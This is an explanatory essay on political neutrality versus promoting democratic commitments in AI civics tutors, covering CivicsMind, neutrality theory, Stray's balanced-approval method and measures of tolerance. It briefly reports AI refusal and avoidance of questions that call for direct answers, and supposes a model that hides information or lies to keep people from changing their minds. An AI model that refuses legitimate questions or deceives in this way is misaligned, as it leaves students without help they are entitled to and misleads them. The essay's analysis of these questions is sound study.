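# Political neutrality and democratic commitments in AI tutors for civic education

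## What an AI civics tutor is and what is in dispute

An AI civics tutor is a chatbot that a school, company or nonprofit has set up to teach students how their government works and how to take part in it. It explains, asks questions and comments on students' answers, over one conversation or many. Whoever builds it has to decide how it will handle political questions. They can have it stay neutral, or they can have it stay out of disputes over party and policy but try to strengthen attitudes that democratic government relies on, such as tolerance of opponents and acceptance of honest election results. Human teachers faced the same choice long before chatbots existed.

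One current example is CivicsMind, a free website launched in August 2026 by the Institute for Humane Studies, an American nonprofit that supports scholarship in the classical liberal tradition. The institute's launch announcement, *CivicsMind* (2026), describes a tutor with no access to the open internet. It answers only from a fixed library: the Constitution and Bill of Rights, the Federalist Papers (essays of 1787 and 1788 arguing for ratification of the Constitution), the record of Congress, decades of Supreme Court rulings, and civics curricula that the institute calls vetted and nonpartisan. The tutor supports its claims with numbered citations and ends its answers with suggested reading. When asked how the three branches check one another, it starts with James Madison's Federalist No. 51, then covers the spending power, the veto, confirmation, impeachment and judicial review, and finally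 suggests reading No. 51.

CivicsMind declines to say which party is right about the Second Amendment, which protects a right to keep and bear arms. When a user asks, it replies that its purpose is to help students think such questions through, then sets out the amendment's two clauses, three leading Supreme Court decisions (Heller, McDonald and Bruen) and the points still disputed in the courts. But when a user asks whether the First Amendment protects hateful speech, the tutor answers yes and explains the rule from Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), under which the government may punish advocacy only if it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

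Jim Ronyak, who manages information technology at the institute, says in the announcement that CivicsMind "won't give a student the answer". That suits the gun question, because no court can rule on which party is right. The speech question, however, has a known answer, because it is about what the law is and the Supreme Court has ruled on hateful speech. A student who asked whether the First Amendment *should* protect hateful speech would be asking a question like the one about guns.

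One tester asked whether the Constitution, or the tutor's instructions for presenting it, rested on unexamined philosophical assumptions. CivicsMind's reply listed four in the Constitution and added that the tutor's own nonpartisanship "is not neutral—it is itself a philosophical stance". According to the reply, that stance favors independent reasoning, willingness to admit one may be wrong, and open competition between ideas, and is defensible but open to question. The institute chose these exchanges for a launch announcement, so they are better evidence of what the institute wanted from the tutor than of how the tutor behaves across thousands of conversations.

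### What sets a tutor's behaviour

The Federalist Papers contain nothing about CivicsMind's nonpartisanship, so the last answer must have come from outside the library. A tutor's replies depend on several layers controlled by different people, any of whom can add a policy on politics.

A developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic first trains a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Political leanings can enter at the first stage through the mix of views in the text, and at the second through the developer's or the raters' sense of what makes a good answer about abortion or immigration. A school cannot change this training and can only choose a different model.

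Rating answers requires a standard. Some developers publish theirs as a model specification, a document that describes how their AI models should behave and usually includes rules for contested political topics. Developers use it to guide training. It also sets an order of priority for conflicting instructions. Broadly, the developer's rules outrank those of a school or company, which outrank the student's requests.

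The organisation that sets up the tutor then writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the student's first message. A civics company can instruct the tutor never to say which party is right, to ask for a student's reasons before explaining anything, or to encourage respect for opponents. The system prompt gives schools and companies their most direct control over the tutor, and they can change it in minutes.

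Many tutors also have a source library. When a student asks a question, a search program finds matching passages and gives them to the model, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The library limits which facts and arguments the tutor can draw on, and the citations let the student check the answer. The library does not determine how much weight the model gives each passage. People can also dispute the choice of sources. The Institute for Humane Studies names the Federalist Papers in its list but not the essays of the Anti-Federalists, who opposed ratification, though its curricula may well cover them.

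The remaining layer is the tutor's memory of the student. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how ChatGPT condenses a user's past conversations and draws on them later, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Even with memory off, a model can often still see the user's full name, rough location and usage data. A tutor with memory can return to what a student found hard last week, but it can also give two classmates different political content in reply to the same question. The Princeton study found a small tilt towards the user's own party when memory was on.

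### Purpose-built tutors and general chatbots

A student who opens ChatGPT to finish a civics worksheet is using something quite different from CivicsMind, even if the two run on similar models. The company wrote ChatGPT's system prompt without a civics lesson in mind, and no teacher chose the sources. Its memory may hold months of conversation about other things. The student sets the task, which may simply be to have ChatGPT write the essay.

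Patel's *Who Governs the Algorithm* reports on a panel at a national symposium on civic education, where speakers favoured "narrowly applied AI", meaning tools designed for a particular learning goal. Some feared that general-purpose chatbots would take over reasoning and writing before students had learned to do either. Other panellists worried more about the effects of keeping AI out of schools, since students in richer communities already have it at home and many others will encounter it only in class.

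Another way to draw the line is by task. Blum, who helps run a school in California, argues in *AI, Elections and the Making of an Informed Electorate* that a chatbot may reasonably find a candidate's voting record, but the student should decide what to make of it. If a student asks whether a candidate is "good on immigration", the reply has to depend on somebody's definition of "good". Blum also sits on the board of Vote Smart, a nonpartisan organisation that has long supplied facts about candidates, so she is partly recommending her own organisation's approach.

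Civic Sage, a Vote Smart chatbot that took two years to build, answers questions about candidates using only Vote Smart's research, according to EdSurge's *Can Schools Prepare Students to Vote Without Telling Them What to Think?*. It gives facts without opinions or persuasive arguments and leaves the lesson to the teacher.

The other civics tools available in 2026 serve quite different users. iCivics, a nonprofit that publishes civics games and lesson materials, has an AI tool called ASK iCivics that helps teachers find resources, put them in sequence and match them to state standards. It searches only the organisation's own library, and iCivics' *A Tale of Modern Prep* describes it as closed to students. CivicChats, covered in UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, helps people reason about ballot measures, but its University of Chicago team designed it for voters,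 not schools. CivicsMind is the only one of the four that is fully a tutor for students, and its launch announcement does not state how many schools use it. Schools with a general tutoring product can also use that for civics.

### How many people ask chatbots about elections

According to Princeton CITP, between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, "depending on how you ask". The low figure comes from the Pew Research Center and the high one from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center.

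Pew's 8% figure covers only adults who said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The 40% figure, as the Princeton researchers describe it, covers people who have used any kind of AI for information about any election. A question that broad could include a lot of ordinary searching. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026) found that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, but only 13% use chatbots to get news. Wording probably explains most of the gap between the two figures, although differences in how the surveys found their respondents may add to it.

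Other polls give figures from 4% to about 20%, again depending on what they asked. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 4% of adults said a chatbot was the first place they would check a news item about the midterms, while 11% said they got information about the government from one at least daily. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll of registered voters in which 15% expected to seek political information from chatbots. Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* relays a figure from Britain, where one in five adults said they had used a chatbot or an AI search service to look up information on that year's elections.

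The local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) describes what these users wanted. Of the 427 people in Pew's sample who had asked a chatbot about the election, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is roughly 3% of all adults. Adults under 50 were more likely than older adults to use chatbots for election information (11% against 4%).

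These surveys cover adults, so they are only indirect evidence about school students. But Gottfried and colleagues note that looking things up is one of the main uses of chatbots among American teenagers too.

### The aims of civic education and the two policies

Civic education prepares people to understand and take part in self-government. Educators usually aim to develop knowledge, skills and dispositions (settled attitudes and habits). A George Washington University summary of a report on AI in civic education uses the same three categories and adds civic behaviour.

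A lesson on a close state election could serve all three aims. Students gain knowledge by learning who counts the ballots, when a recount happens and who certifies the result. They practice a skill by checking a viral claim about missing ballots against court records. The third aim, disposition, concerns whether they come to accept a fair count that their own candidate lost.

People argue about the first two aims, mostly over which facts belong in the lesson and which sources deserve trust, but few would object to a tutor trying to make students better informed or better at checking claims. Dispositions are harder because the tutor is trying to change what students value or are willing to do, and their families may not share that aim. In the AP-NORC poll, 34% of adults said they had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in government certifications to give accurate information about the outcome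 of the 2026 midterms, 33% had a moderate amount, and 32% had little or none. A tutor that teaches students to accept certified results will contradict what many of them hear at home. Its defenders can reply that the commitment they have in mind is a willingness to judge fraud claims by evidence and accept a fair result, rather than faith in officials.

The two policies differ on this third aim. Under a neutrality policy, the tutor should not favour any side on political questions. Under a promotion policy, the tutor should try to strengthen named democratic commitments in its students while staying neutral on other political questions.

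Suppose a student writes that supporters of the other party should lose the right to hold rallies. Under either policy, the tutor can explain the First Amendment and what courts have held about public assembly. A tutor with a promotion policy also argues that opponents deserve the same rights as oneself, and its makers count it as a success if the student is persuaded. A strictly neutral tutor lays out the arguments and leaves the student to judge. If its students' views kept shifting in one direction, its makers would have reason to look for a fault. The practical difference between the policies depends on what "favour" means, since a rule against favouring parties leaves far more room to teach tolerance than a rule against favouring any contested value.

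Most proposals combine political neutrality with the promotion of some democratic attitudes. iCivics' *Core Principles for AI/Emerging Technology Use* commits the organisation to nonpartisanship and pluralism, but also expresses the belief that democracy "must be learned, practiced, and renewed by each generation" and the hope that young people will believe in their country's future. Blum wants a chatbot that offers no opinions, but she also wants human teachers to teach students to listen to people who disagree with them and to change their minds when the evidence calls for it. Even CivicsMind, which does not address the party question, is designed to answer with intellectual humility. So the practical disagreement is more about which democratic attitudes schools should teach, and whether a machine should teach them, than about whether schools should teach any.

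## What political neutrality can mean, and whether it is possible

People who agree that an AI tutor should not favour any side can mean different things by "favour". Some want the tutor to keep silent about politics. Others want it to give each side equal space, or equally good help. Others care more about what its makers intend, or which side gains, than about the wording of its answers.

Suppose a student asks whether the voting age should be 16. The US Constitution forbids states to deny the vote to citizens 18 or older because of their age, but a state may set a lower voting age. Austria lets 16-year-olds vote in national elections, and a few American cities let them vote in local ones. The tutor therefore has both facts to teach and a disagreement that the facts alone do not resolve.

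### Five senses of neutrality

A silent tutor declines to answer, and perhaps suggests asking a teacher. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) distinguish refusal from avoidance, where a model gives related information without answering the question. Replying "The voting age in the United States is 18" to someone who asks what the voting age should be would be avoidance. Avoidance can still favor one side. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies with the current share, they note, the reader may take the reply as approval of that share.

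A tutor that gives equal space writes one paragraph for lowering the voting age and another of the same length against it. Anyone can check this by counting words, but paragraphs of equal length can easily differ in quality. The tutor might support one side with turnout figures from Austria and the other only with a remark that teenagers are immature.

Equal quality of help, or even-handedness, deals with that fault. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic trains its Claude models to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how Claude grades pairs of answers to opposed requests and fails a pair if one answer is noticeably stronger in argument, evidence or structure. An even-handed tutor can still write something one-sided. If one student wants help with a speech for letting 16-year-olds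 vote and a classmate wants help with a speech against it, the tutor helps both equally well, without giving the two views equal space in either speech.

The remaining two senses come from political philosophy, where the usual question is how a state should treat rival "conceptions of the good", meaning views of what makes a life worth living. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, defines neutrality of aim as a ban on policies meant to make one such view more or less successful. For a tutor, this means that nobody who trains or instructs it is trying to move students towards either answer on the voting age.

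A good aim does not guarantee fair treatment. Patten imagines legislators who give one church official status without believing its doctrine, only because the link will strengthen the state's authority. Similarly, if a tutoring company found that parents complained less about arguments for keeping the age at 18, it might drop the other arguments to reduce complaints. Students would then hear only one side, even though nobody had set out to persuade them.

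Neutrality of effect means that neither side gains. Suppose 12 students in a class favour lowering the voting age to 16 and the other 18 oppose it. If 15 favour it after a discussion with the tutor, the tutor has failed this test, however fair the discussion was. Patten points out that almost no policy passes, since even protecting basic liberties makes some ways of life harder to sustain. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes a further problem for AI. A developer could train a model until its conversations never shifted anyone's vote, but such a model might hide information, or even lie, to stop people changing their minds.

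Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to equalise what it provides but not the results. If a town opens a field to any team that signs up, softball players may benefit far more than the few residents who want to play cricket but can never form a team, but the town has treated them alike. Equal space and even-handedness are both standards of this kind. They suit a tutor better than neutrality of effect does, because the tutor's makers control what goes into an answer but not what a student concludes from it.

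### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others, and argue that full neutrality is impossible for both conceptual and technical reasons.

Fisher and colleagues begin their conceptual case by arguing that a commitment to neutrality already affirms tolerance and civility, and so ranks some values above others. This is compatible with neutrality as Patten describes it, a "downstream" value that people adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral between the two. Fisher and colleagues concede much of this when they allow that neutrality in justifying political principles may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. The CivicsMind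 tutor made a similar concession when it called its own nonpartisanship a philosophical stance.

So the premise is true, but it does not rule out a neutral tutor. A school cannot defend such a tutor on grounds that an opponent of tolerance would accept, but it can still have the tutor treat both sides of the voting-age debate alike. The premise also makes the neutrality and promotion policies more alike, since even a neutral tutor acts on a democratic commitment. But trying to make students tolerant is different from acting on tolerance, and it needs its own argument.

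Fisher and colleagues add that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is still a view. A tutor that compromised on a voting age of 17 would be taking a third position. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) illustrates the problem with a numerical example. If one person wants –4 units of something and another wants 6, a government can supply 1 and be equally far from both. But if a third person wants exactly 1, the same policy favours that person. This rules out neutrality as a midpoint, but it doesn't apply to a tutor that explains the case for each age and recommends none.

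Doing nothing does not guarantee neutrality either, since inaction tends to favour the stronger side. Iwasa repeats an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two children ask their father to intervene in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. A tutor that stays silent likewise leaves students with whatever they have already heard at home or online, which helps the view that dominates there.

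The last conceptual premise is that nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. This premise is more persuasive for governments than for AI tutors. A system prompt records what a school or company asked for, and researchers can survey students before and after lessons. A developer's aims in training the model are harder to discover.

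Models pick up political leanings from their training text and from the people who rate their answers. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI summary for policymakers, adds that designers make many choices about data and responses, any of which can introduce bias. A model also varies its answers to the same question, so a tutor that is balanced on average can still give one student a slanted reply. Users' wording can tilt a conversation too, as when a student asks "Why are adults so afraid of letting us vote?" Developers can reduce all of these biases, but Fisher and colleagues call removing them completely an unsolved problem.

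### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues reject full neutrality but recommend approximating it. They cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Raz is an odd choice of support because he opposed basing political philosophy on neutrality about human values, according to the British Academy's memoir of him, and Iwasa reads him as arguing that a state cannot even approximate neutrality. Neutrality may still be a matter of degree, but citing Raz is not enough to show it.

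Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole AI system, and one to all the systems in use.

| Technique | On the voting-age question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The tutor declines to answer | The student gets no help, and refusing one side more often is itself a bias |
| Avoidance | The tutor gives related facts only | The reply can frustrate the student or hint at a view |
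| Reasonable pluralism | The tutor explains every reasonable view | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, and answers grow long |
| Output transparency | The tutor gives a one-sided answer and labels it | A labelled bias can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | The tutor answers every student alike | The tutor cannot adapt to the student |
| Reflective neutrality | The tutor mirrors the student's own view | The student's existing bias may harden |
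| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | Students who know about a bias can still absorb it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Students choose among tutors with different leanings | Answers conflict, and students need to know each tutor's leaning |

Reflective neutrality and neutrality through diversity, which were not designed for classrooms, suit them poorly. A tutor that mirrored each student's views would teach two classmates different politics. Diversity among tutors does little to help a student whose school has bought only one.

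Iwasa thinks that if full neutrality is impossible, it doesn't make sense to aim for something near it, at least for governments. His numbers show one way the attempt can go wrong. If three people want –4, 1 and 6 units and the state supplies 1,000, it misses what they want by 1,004, 999 and 994 units. These distances are almost the same in proportion, but all three people are badly served. Similarly, a tutor that refuses to answer treats everyone equally by helping nobody. An approximation of neutrality therefore has to combine equality with some standard of usefulness.

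A technique that makes a tutor more neutral in one sense can make it less neutral in another. Explaining every reasonable view, for example, serves even-handedness but may well change students' minds, which violates neutrality of effect. A school that asks a company for a "more neutral" tutor therefore has to say which sense it means. It can then compare tutors without knowing what a perfectly neutral one would look like. A tutor that gives three well-sourced arguments for letting 16-year-olds vote and a caricature of the other side is less even-handed than one that gives three well-sourced arguments for each side. The argument that neutrality is impossible doesn't prevent this comparison, although it does rule out a simple overall claim to be neutral.

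### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a way to combine equality with usefulness. On a controversial question, a model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would accept as fairly including their view, with the same percentage approving on every side. He calls this maximum equal approval. Survey respondents judge whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether they like it or agree with it. Stray adapted this standard from Wikipedia's policy on neutral articles.

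Suppose researchers test three answers to the voting-age question on supporters and opponents of voting at 16. Answer A argues for 16 and mentions objections briefly. Answer B gives each side one strong paragraph. Answer C declines to discuss the question. The approval rates in this example are invented.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Lower of the two | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
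| A | 95% | 45% | 45% | 70% | 50 points |
| B | 66% | 62% | 62% | 64% | 4 points |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

Answer A has the highest average approval, but while nearly every supporter likes it, most opponents do not. The refusal has the smallest gap in approval between the two groups. Answer B has the highest approval from the group that likes it less, at 62%, and choosing it for that reason is one way to apply Stray's principle.

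Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, state the principle formally. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval in one group and no lower approval in the other. For example, if both groups prefer answer B to answer C, C is discarded. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these they pick the most balanced answer, which can be defined as the one with the smallest gap between the two groups' approval, the smallest ratio between them, or the highest minimum approval.

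In theory, all three definitions lead to the same point, where the two groups approve equally. With only a few answers to choose from, they can lead to different choices. For example, one answer might have 80% approval in one group and 60% in the other, while a second answer has 59% and 62%. The first answer has the higher minimum, but the second has the smaller gap. Choosing the second lowers approval by 21 points in one group and raises it by 2 in the other. In the researchers' own data, the choice of definition made little difference.

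Those data came from 7,434 Americans, who rated AI answers to politically charged questions on 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. The researchers converted agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 to 1. An answer with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on trade-offs scored 0.68 with people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with those on the more liberal side. It came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%. Grok's ordinary answers also scored almost equally with both sides, but lower, at 0.60 and 0.61. Four other models' ordinary answers scored higher with liberals than with conservatives, and the gap was widest for GPT's, at 0.72 against 0.60.

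On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that argued their own side, but among conservatives on abortion it was 26% lower. The participants were adults judging one written reply at a time, while a tutor teaches over many replies. Approval also doesn't show whether a student would learn from an explanation.

The method works poorly when one side holds a false belief. Suppose recounts and courts have found an election honest, but half the public thinks fraud decided it. A plain account might win 90% approval from one side and 25% from the other, while a vague one wins 60% and 50%. The vague account would then be preferred, because its lowest approval is 50% rather than 25%. Stray and colleagues limited their study to disputes about values, partly for this reason. They suspect that people would also mark down misleading arguments,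 which would push answers towards the truth, but they leave that for future research. Stray's earlier essay suggests giving flat-earthers the best case for a flat earth, in the hope that the case for a round one would convince them. A tutor could take that approach with one sceptical student, but doing so with every established fact would waste a class's time.

Many questions also have more than two sides. On the voting age, for example, some people want votes at 16 in local elections only, and others would raise the age. Stray puts the practical limit at perhaps three to five groups, because each extra view lengthens the answer and may make the other groups less likely to approve of it. He and his colleagues suggest a method for choosing the groups that guarantees a place to any cohesive group above a certain share of the population, which is a quarter when there are four places.

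A small minority can therefore have no guaranteed place in the comparison, but if it is included, its approval counts as much as a majority's. Suppose a few people want votes at 12, and that 20% of them approve of answer A, 25% of answer B and 40% of the refusal. If they are added to the table as a third group, the refusal wins because its lowest approval rate in any group is now higher than that of A or B, even though supporters and opponents of votes at 16 both liked it least. Any group that is hard enough to please can have this effect. Approval scores don't determine which groups should count, so whoever builds the tutor must decide.

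### The case for a neutral tutor

An old argument for neutral teaching is that students should be able to form their own judgement. *A Contractualist Approach to Politicized Education* (Pike, 2023) traces it to Nicolas de Condorcet, writing on public education during the French Revolution. Condorcet accepted that schools should teach the constitution as a fact, but he objected to teaching it as something to adore, which he called a "political religion", because he wanted citizens who could judge their laws and correct them. Pike adds that children are especially ready to accept what educators tell them. This might be a bigger problem with an AI tutor that is patient, fluent and always available.

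A more practical reason for neutrality is trust across parties. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, who found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* argues that ChatGPT works as a tool for learning only if people trust it to be objective. A public school has to keep the confidence of parents who vote for different parties. Pike suggests that teachers who practise neutrality judiciously may also prevent laws restricting what they can say.

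Neutrality also limits the power of whoever controls the tutor. One company's tutor could reach students across a whole country, whereas a teacher with strong opinions reaches a limited number of students, who will also have other teachers. Fairness is also at issue. Patten argues that a town wrongs its other taxpayers if it builds an expensive lacrosse facility and provides nothing comparable for people with different interests. A public school that spent everyone's taxes on a tutor that promoted one party's views would face the same complaint.

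Governments can use a demand for neutrality to exert power. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors. Fortune described Anthropic as promoting its even-handedness while the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI". Stray (2025), in *Politically Neutral AI*, criticized the order for not defining neutrality. Officials who can decide case by case what counts as neutral can push their own politics under that name. A published standard that outsiders can test makes this harder.

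The sense of neutrality a school should choose depends on why it wants neutrality. The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* makes the same point about states. A school concerned about students' judgement has reason to choose even-handedness, since students need good arguments to judge between. If the concern is a company's power, the school has reason to choose neutrality of aim, and to want the tutor's instructions published so that outsiders can check for it. None of these reasons gives much support to silence, except where a school doubts that its tutor can handle a topic fairly at all.

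### False balance and the status quo

Critics of neutrality argue that presenting two sides can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. Fisher and colleagues list this "both-sidesism" among the drawbacks of pluralism. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcast stations in the United States to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that critics complained of false equivalence and of airtime for fringe opinions. Many people also believe that stations responded by avoiding the controversial issues they were required to cover.

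AI models can make the same mistake. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that, in their judgement, called for a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several perspectives 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17%. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures don't show how current tutors behave, but it would be worth a school checking whether its tutor answers such questions directly.

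The reply is that neutrality applies to open questions, and that a tutor can treat every claim with equal care without reaching the same verdict on each. An even-handed tutor tells a student that 16-year-olds cannot vote for president, but presents the strongest case on each side if the student asks whether they should be able to. Pike observes that most Americans would find it absurd to teach the pros and cons of slavery. An even-handed tutor has no duty to do so. The objection is therefore strong against giving every claim equal space, but much weaker against even-handedness on open questions. A school still needs a rule for telling open questions from settled ones.

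Partisans can also see false balance on any issue where they are sure they are right. One participant in the Berkeley study rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers, which help parents pay for private schooling, saying "There are not two sides of this coin", though voucher supporters would presumably disagree. If a tutor dropped one side whenever someone felt that strongly, it could teach few political issues as debates.

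The other main objection is that neutrality implicitly supports existing arrangements. Pike describes the "hidden curriculum", the lessons that students pick up from how a school operates and which facts it teaches. A tutor can explain the voting age in detail and still leave the impression that 18 is natural, because most of its sources present it as a given. Most sixteen-year-olds, who have the most direct interest in changing the rule, cannot vote to change it.

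Stray and colleagues respond to a related criticism from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that formal equality between unequal groups reproduces the inequality. They argue that equal approval gives a minority view more weight than it would get in proportion to its numbers. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other to different sources, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. Pike sees no contradiction between learning the reasons for the present system and being free to change it.

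These replies work reasonably well for an even-handed tutor, which presents the case for lowering the voting age more carefully than many students would otherwise hear it. They work less well where the makers' sources contain little from one side, since the tutor may then sound balanced while presenting that side's case poorly. They do not help a tutor that refuses to answer. A student who asks that tutor about votes at 16 learns no arguments for changing the law or for keeping it, and the law stays as it is.

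## Which democratic commitments are at issue, and the case for and against teaching them

"Democratic values" can mean anything from letting opponents speak to supporting a higher minimum wage, so anyone designing a tutor to promote them has to state which attitudes it should strengthen and what would count as having them. Five attitudes are obvious candidates, and each can be defined quite narrowly.

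Tolerance is the willingness to let people exercise the same civil rights as oneself, even when one dislikes or disagrees with them. It doesn't require liking them or keeping quiet about their mistakes. A student who thinks a religious sect is ridiculous, and says so, is still tolerant if she would let the sect rent the town hall on the same terms as anyone else.

Accepting fair electoral defeat means recognising that the candidate who beat one's own side in an honest election is entitled to take office. A candidate who asks for a recount, sues, and concedes when the courts reject the case has met this standard. Her supporters can still think the winner will govern badly.

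Someone who rejects political violence will not use, threaten or endorse force against people to get their way in politics. They can still strike, boycott and protest noisily. The commitment applies only under a government that people can change peacefully, since few Americans would want a tutor to condemn the Revolution or a slave revolt.

Respect for equal rights means accepting that every citizen has the same basic civil and political rights, whatever their race, religion, sex or party. It overlaps with tolerance but also covers people one feels no hostility towards, such as a wheelchair user who cannot get into a polling place.

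Respect for the rule of law means accepting that officials as well as private citizens must obey the law and the courts, and that people who want a different law should change it by legal means. Civil disobedience is a hard case. Martin Luther King Jr. openly broke laws he considered unjust and accepted the penalty, which he described as showing the highest respect for law. Others would say he broke the rule for a good reason.

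### Four layers of a political question

An argument about an election usually mixes four kinds of disagreement. The first is about facts, such as whether enough people voted illegally to change the result. The second is about norms, such as the norm that losers of fair elections should concede. The third is about institutional policy, such as whether voters should have to show photo identification or be free to vote by mail without giving a reason. The fourth is about party preference, such as which party deserved to win. Disagreements about the other democratic commitments divide in the same way.

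| Commitment | Fact | Norm | Institutional policy | Party preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Did the city refuse the group a permit because of its views? | People one dislikes may use the same rights as oneself | How much notice should a city require for a march? | Which party protects free speech better? |
| Accepting fair defeat | Was there enough fraud to change the result? | Losers of fair elections concede | Should voters need photo ID? | Who should have won? |
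| Rejecting violence | Who attacked whom? | Nobody uses force to win a political dispute | Should the state ban guns at polling places? | Which party is more to blame for threats? |
| Equal rights | Do some citizens wait longer to vote than others? | All citizens have the same basic rights | How many polling places should a county open? | Which party has the better civil rights record? |
| Rule of law | Did the official disobey the court's order? | Officials obey the law like everyone else | Should judges serve fixed terms? | Whose judicial nominees are better? |

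Facts and norms are the easiest commitments to defend promoting. A tutor can support a factual claim with evidence that students of any party can examine. A norm such as conceding after a fair defeat applies to whichever party loses. A school can test a lesson about this norm by swapping the parties' names and checking that the lesson still makes sense.

People who share a democratic norm can disagree about which institutional policies should carry it out. Both sides of the voter ID debate, for example, appeal to fair elections. Supporters argue that voter ID keeps elections honest, while opponents argue that it stops eligible people from voting. A tutor that taught students that anyone who cares about fair elections must support voter ID, or must oppose it, would be presenting one side of this dispute as a shared commitment. A tutor that promoted a preference for one party would be campaigning.

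Separating the layers also helps a tutor find out where a student disagrees. A student who believes that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election may still accept that losers of fair elections should concede. Lecturing him on conceding wouldn't help, because his mistake is about the facts. Another student may know that the count was honest and think his side should have kept power anyway, in which case he needs an argument for the norm of conceding.

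The line between democratic commitments and ordinary policy questions can shift. Southern states once defended literacy tests for voters as an ordinary policy, although officials used them to keep Black citizens from voting. Congress suspended the tests across much of the South in 1965 and later banned them nationwide. Hardly any teacher would now present them as one reasonable option among several. Some opponents of voter ID rules argue that these rules also keep citizens from voting and should not be treated as ordinary policy. A tutor can explain that argument and the reply to it without endorsing either.

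A lesson about facts can also affect the parties unequally. If only one candidate is making false claims of fraud, correcting those claims will hurt that candidate more. This violates neutrality of effect, but it doesn't violate neutrality of aim as long as the tutor would correct the other side just as readily.

### How political scientists measure tolerance

In 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed Americans about the rights of communists, atheists and other unpopular people. He asked, for example, whether such a person should be allowed to make a speech in the respondent's town or teach in a college. When researchers repeated his questions in the 1970s, many more people said yes. In 1979 the political scientists John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus argued that much of this increase in tolerance was illusory, because Stouffer had asked mostly about people on the left,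 and Americans had become less worried about them. Someone who no longer minded communists could answer yes to his questions and still want to silence the Ku Klux Klan.

The three proposed letting each respondent choose the target. In their least-liked-group method, researchers show people a list of groups from across the political spectrum and ask which one they like least. They then ask whether members of that group should be allowed to hold a rally, make a speech, teach in a public school or become president, and whether the government should outlaw the group or tap its phones.

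Suppose there are six such questions, each scored from 1 (least tolerant) to 5 (most tolerant), so totals run from 6 to 30. A student scores 29 when the questions are about environmental protesters, whom she admires, and 11 when they are about white nationalists, the group she likes least. Only the 11 measures her tolerance, because almost anyone, including the supporters of a dictator, would give rights to people they approve of.

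A lesson that makes students feel warmer towards immigrants or evangelical Christians may therefore be worthwhile without making anyone more tolerant. The students may only have stopped disliking that group. To show that tolerance has increased, a tutor's makers would need evidence that students had become more willing to grant rights to a group they still dislike.

The method has weaknesses too. One student may choose a group that merely offends her, while another chooses a group that has killed people, so the same score can reflect different attitudes to danger. It is also easier to support a rally when answering a questionnaire than when the rally is taking place on one's own street.

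### Why a democracy might teach its commitments

In *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993), the political philosopher Amy Gutmann rejects two common views of what schools are for. In what she calls the "family state", schools teach one complete view of the good life. She objects that societies united in this way have always been repressive, citing the witch hunts of Puritan Salem. In the "state of individuals", schools stay neutral between ways of life so that children can choose freely. She objects that this kind of schooling neglects civic virtue, which reasonable citizens value as well as freedom.

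Gutmann's alternative is conscious social reproduction, in which citizens decide democratically how education will prepare the next generation to shape their society. The next generation must be able to change what it inherits, so two principles limit what even a majority may do. Nonrepression forbids the state, and any group within it, to use education to restrict rational deliberation about different ways of life and kinds of society. Nondiscrimination forbids them to exclude any educable child from an education adequate for taking part in democratic politics.

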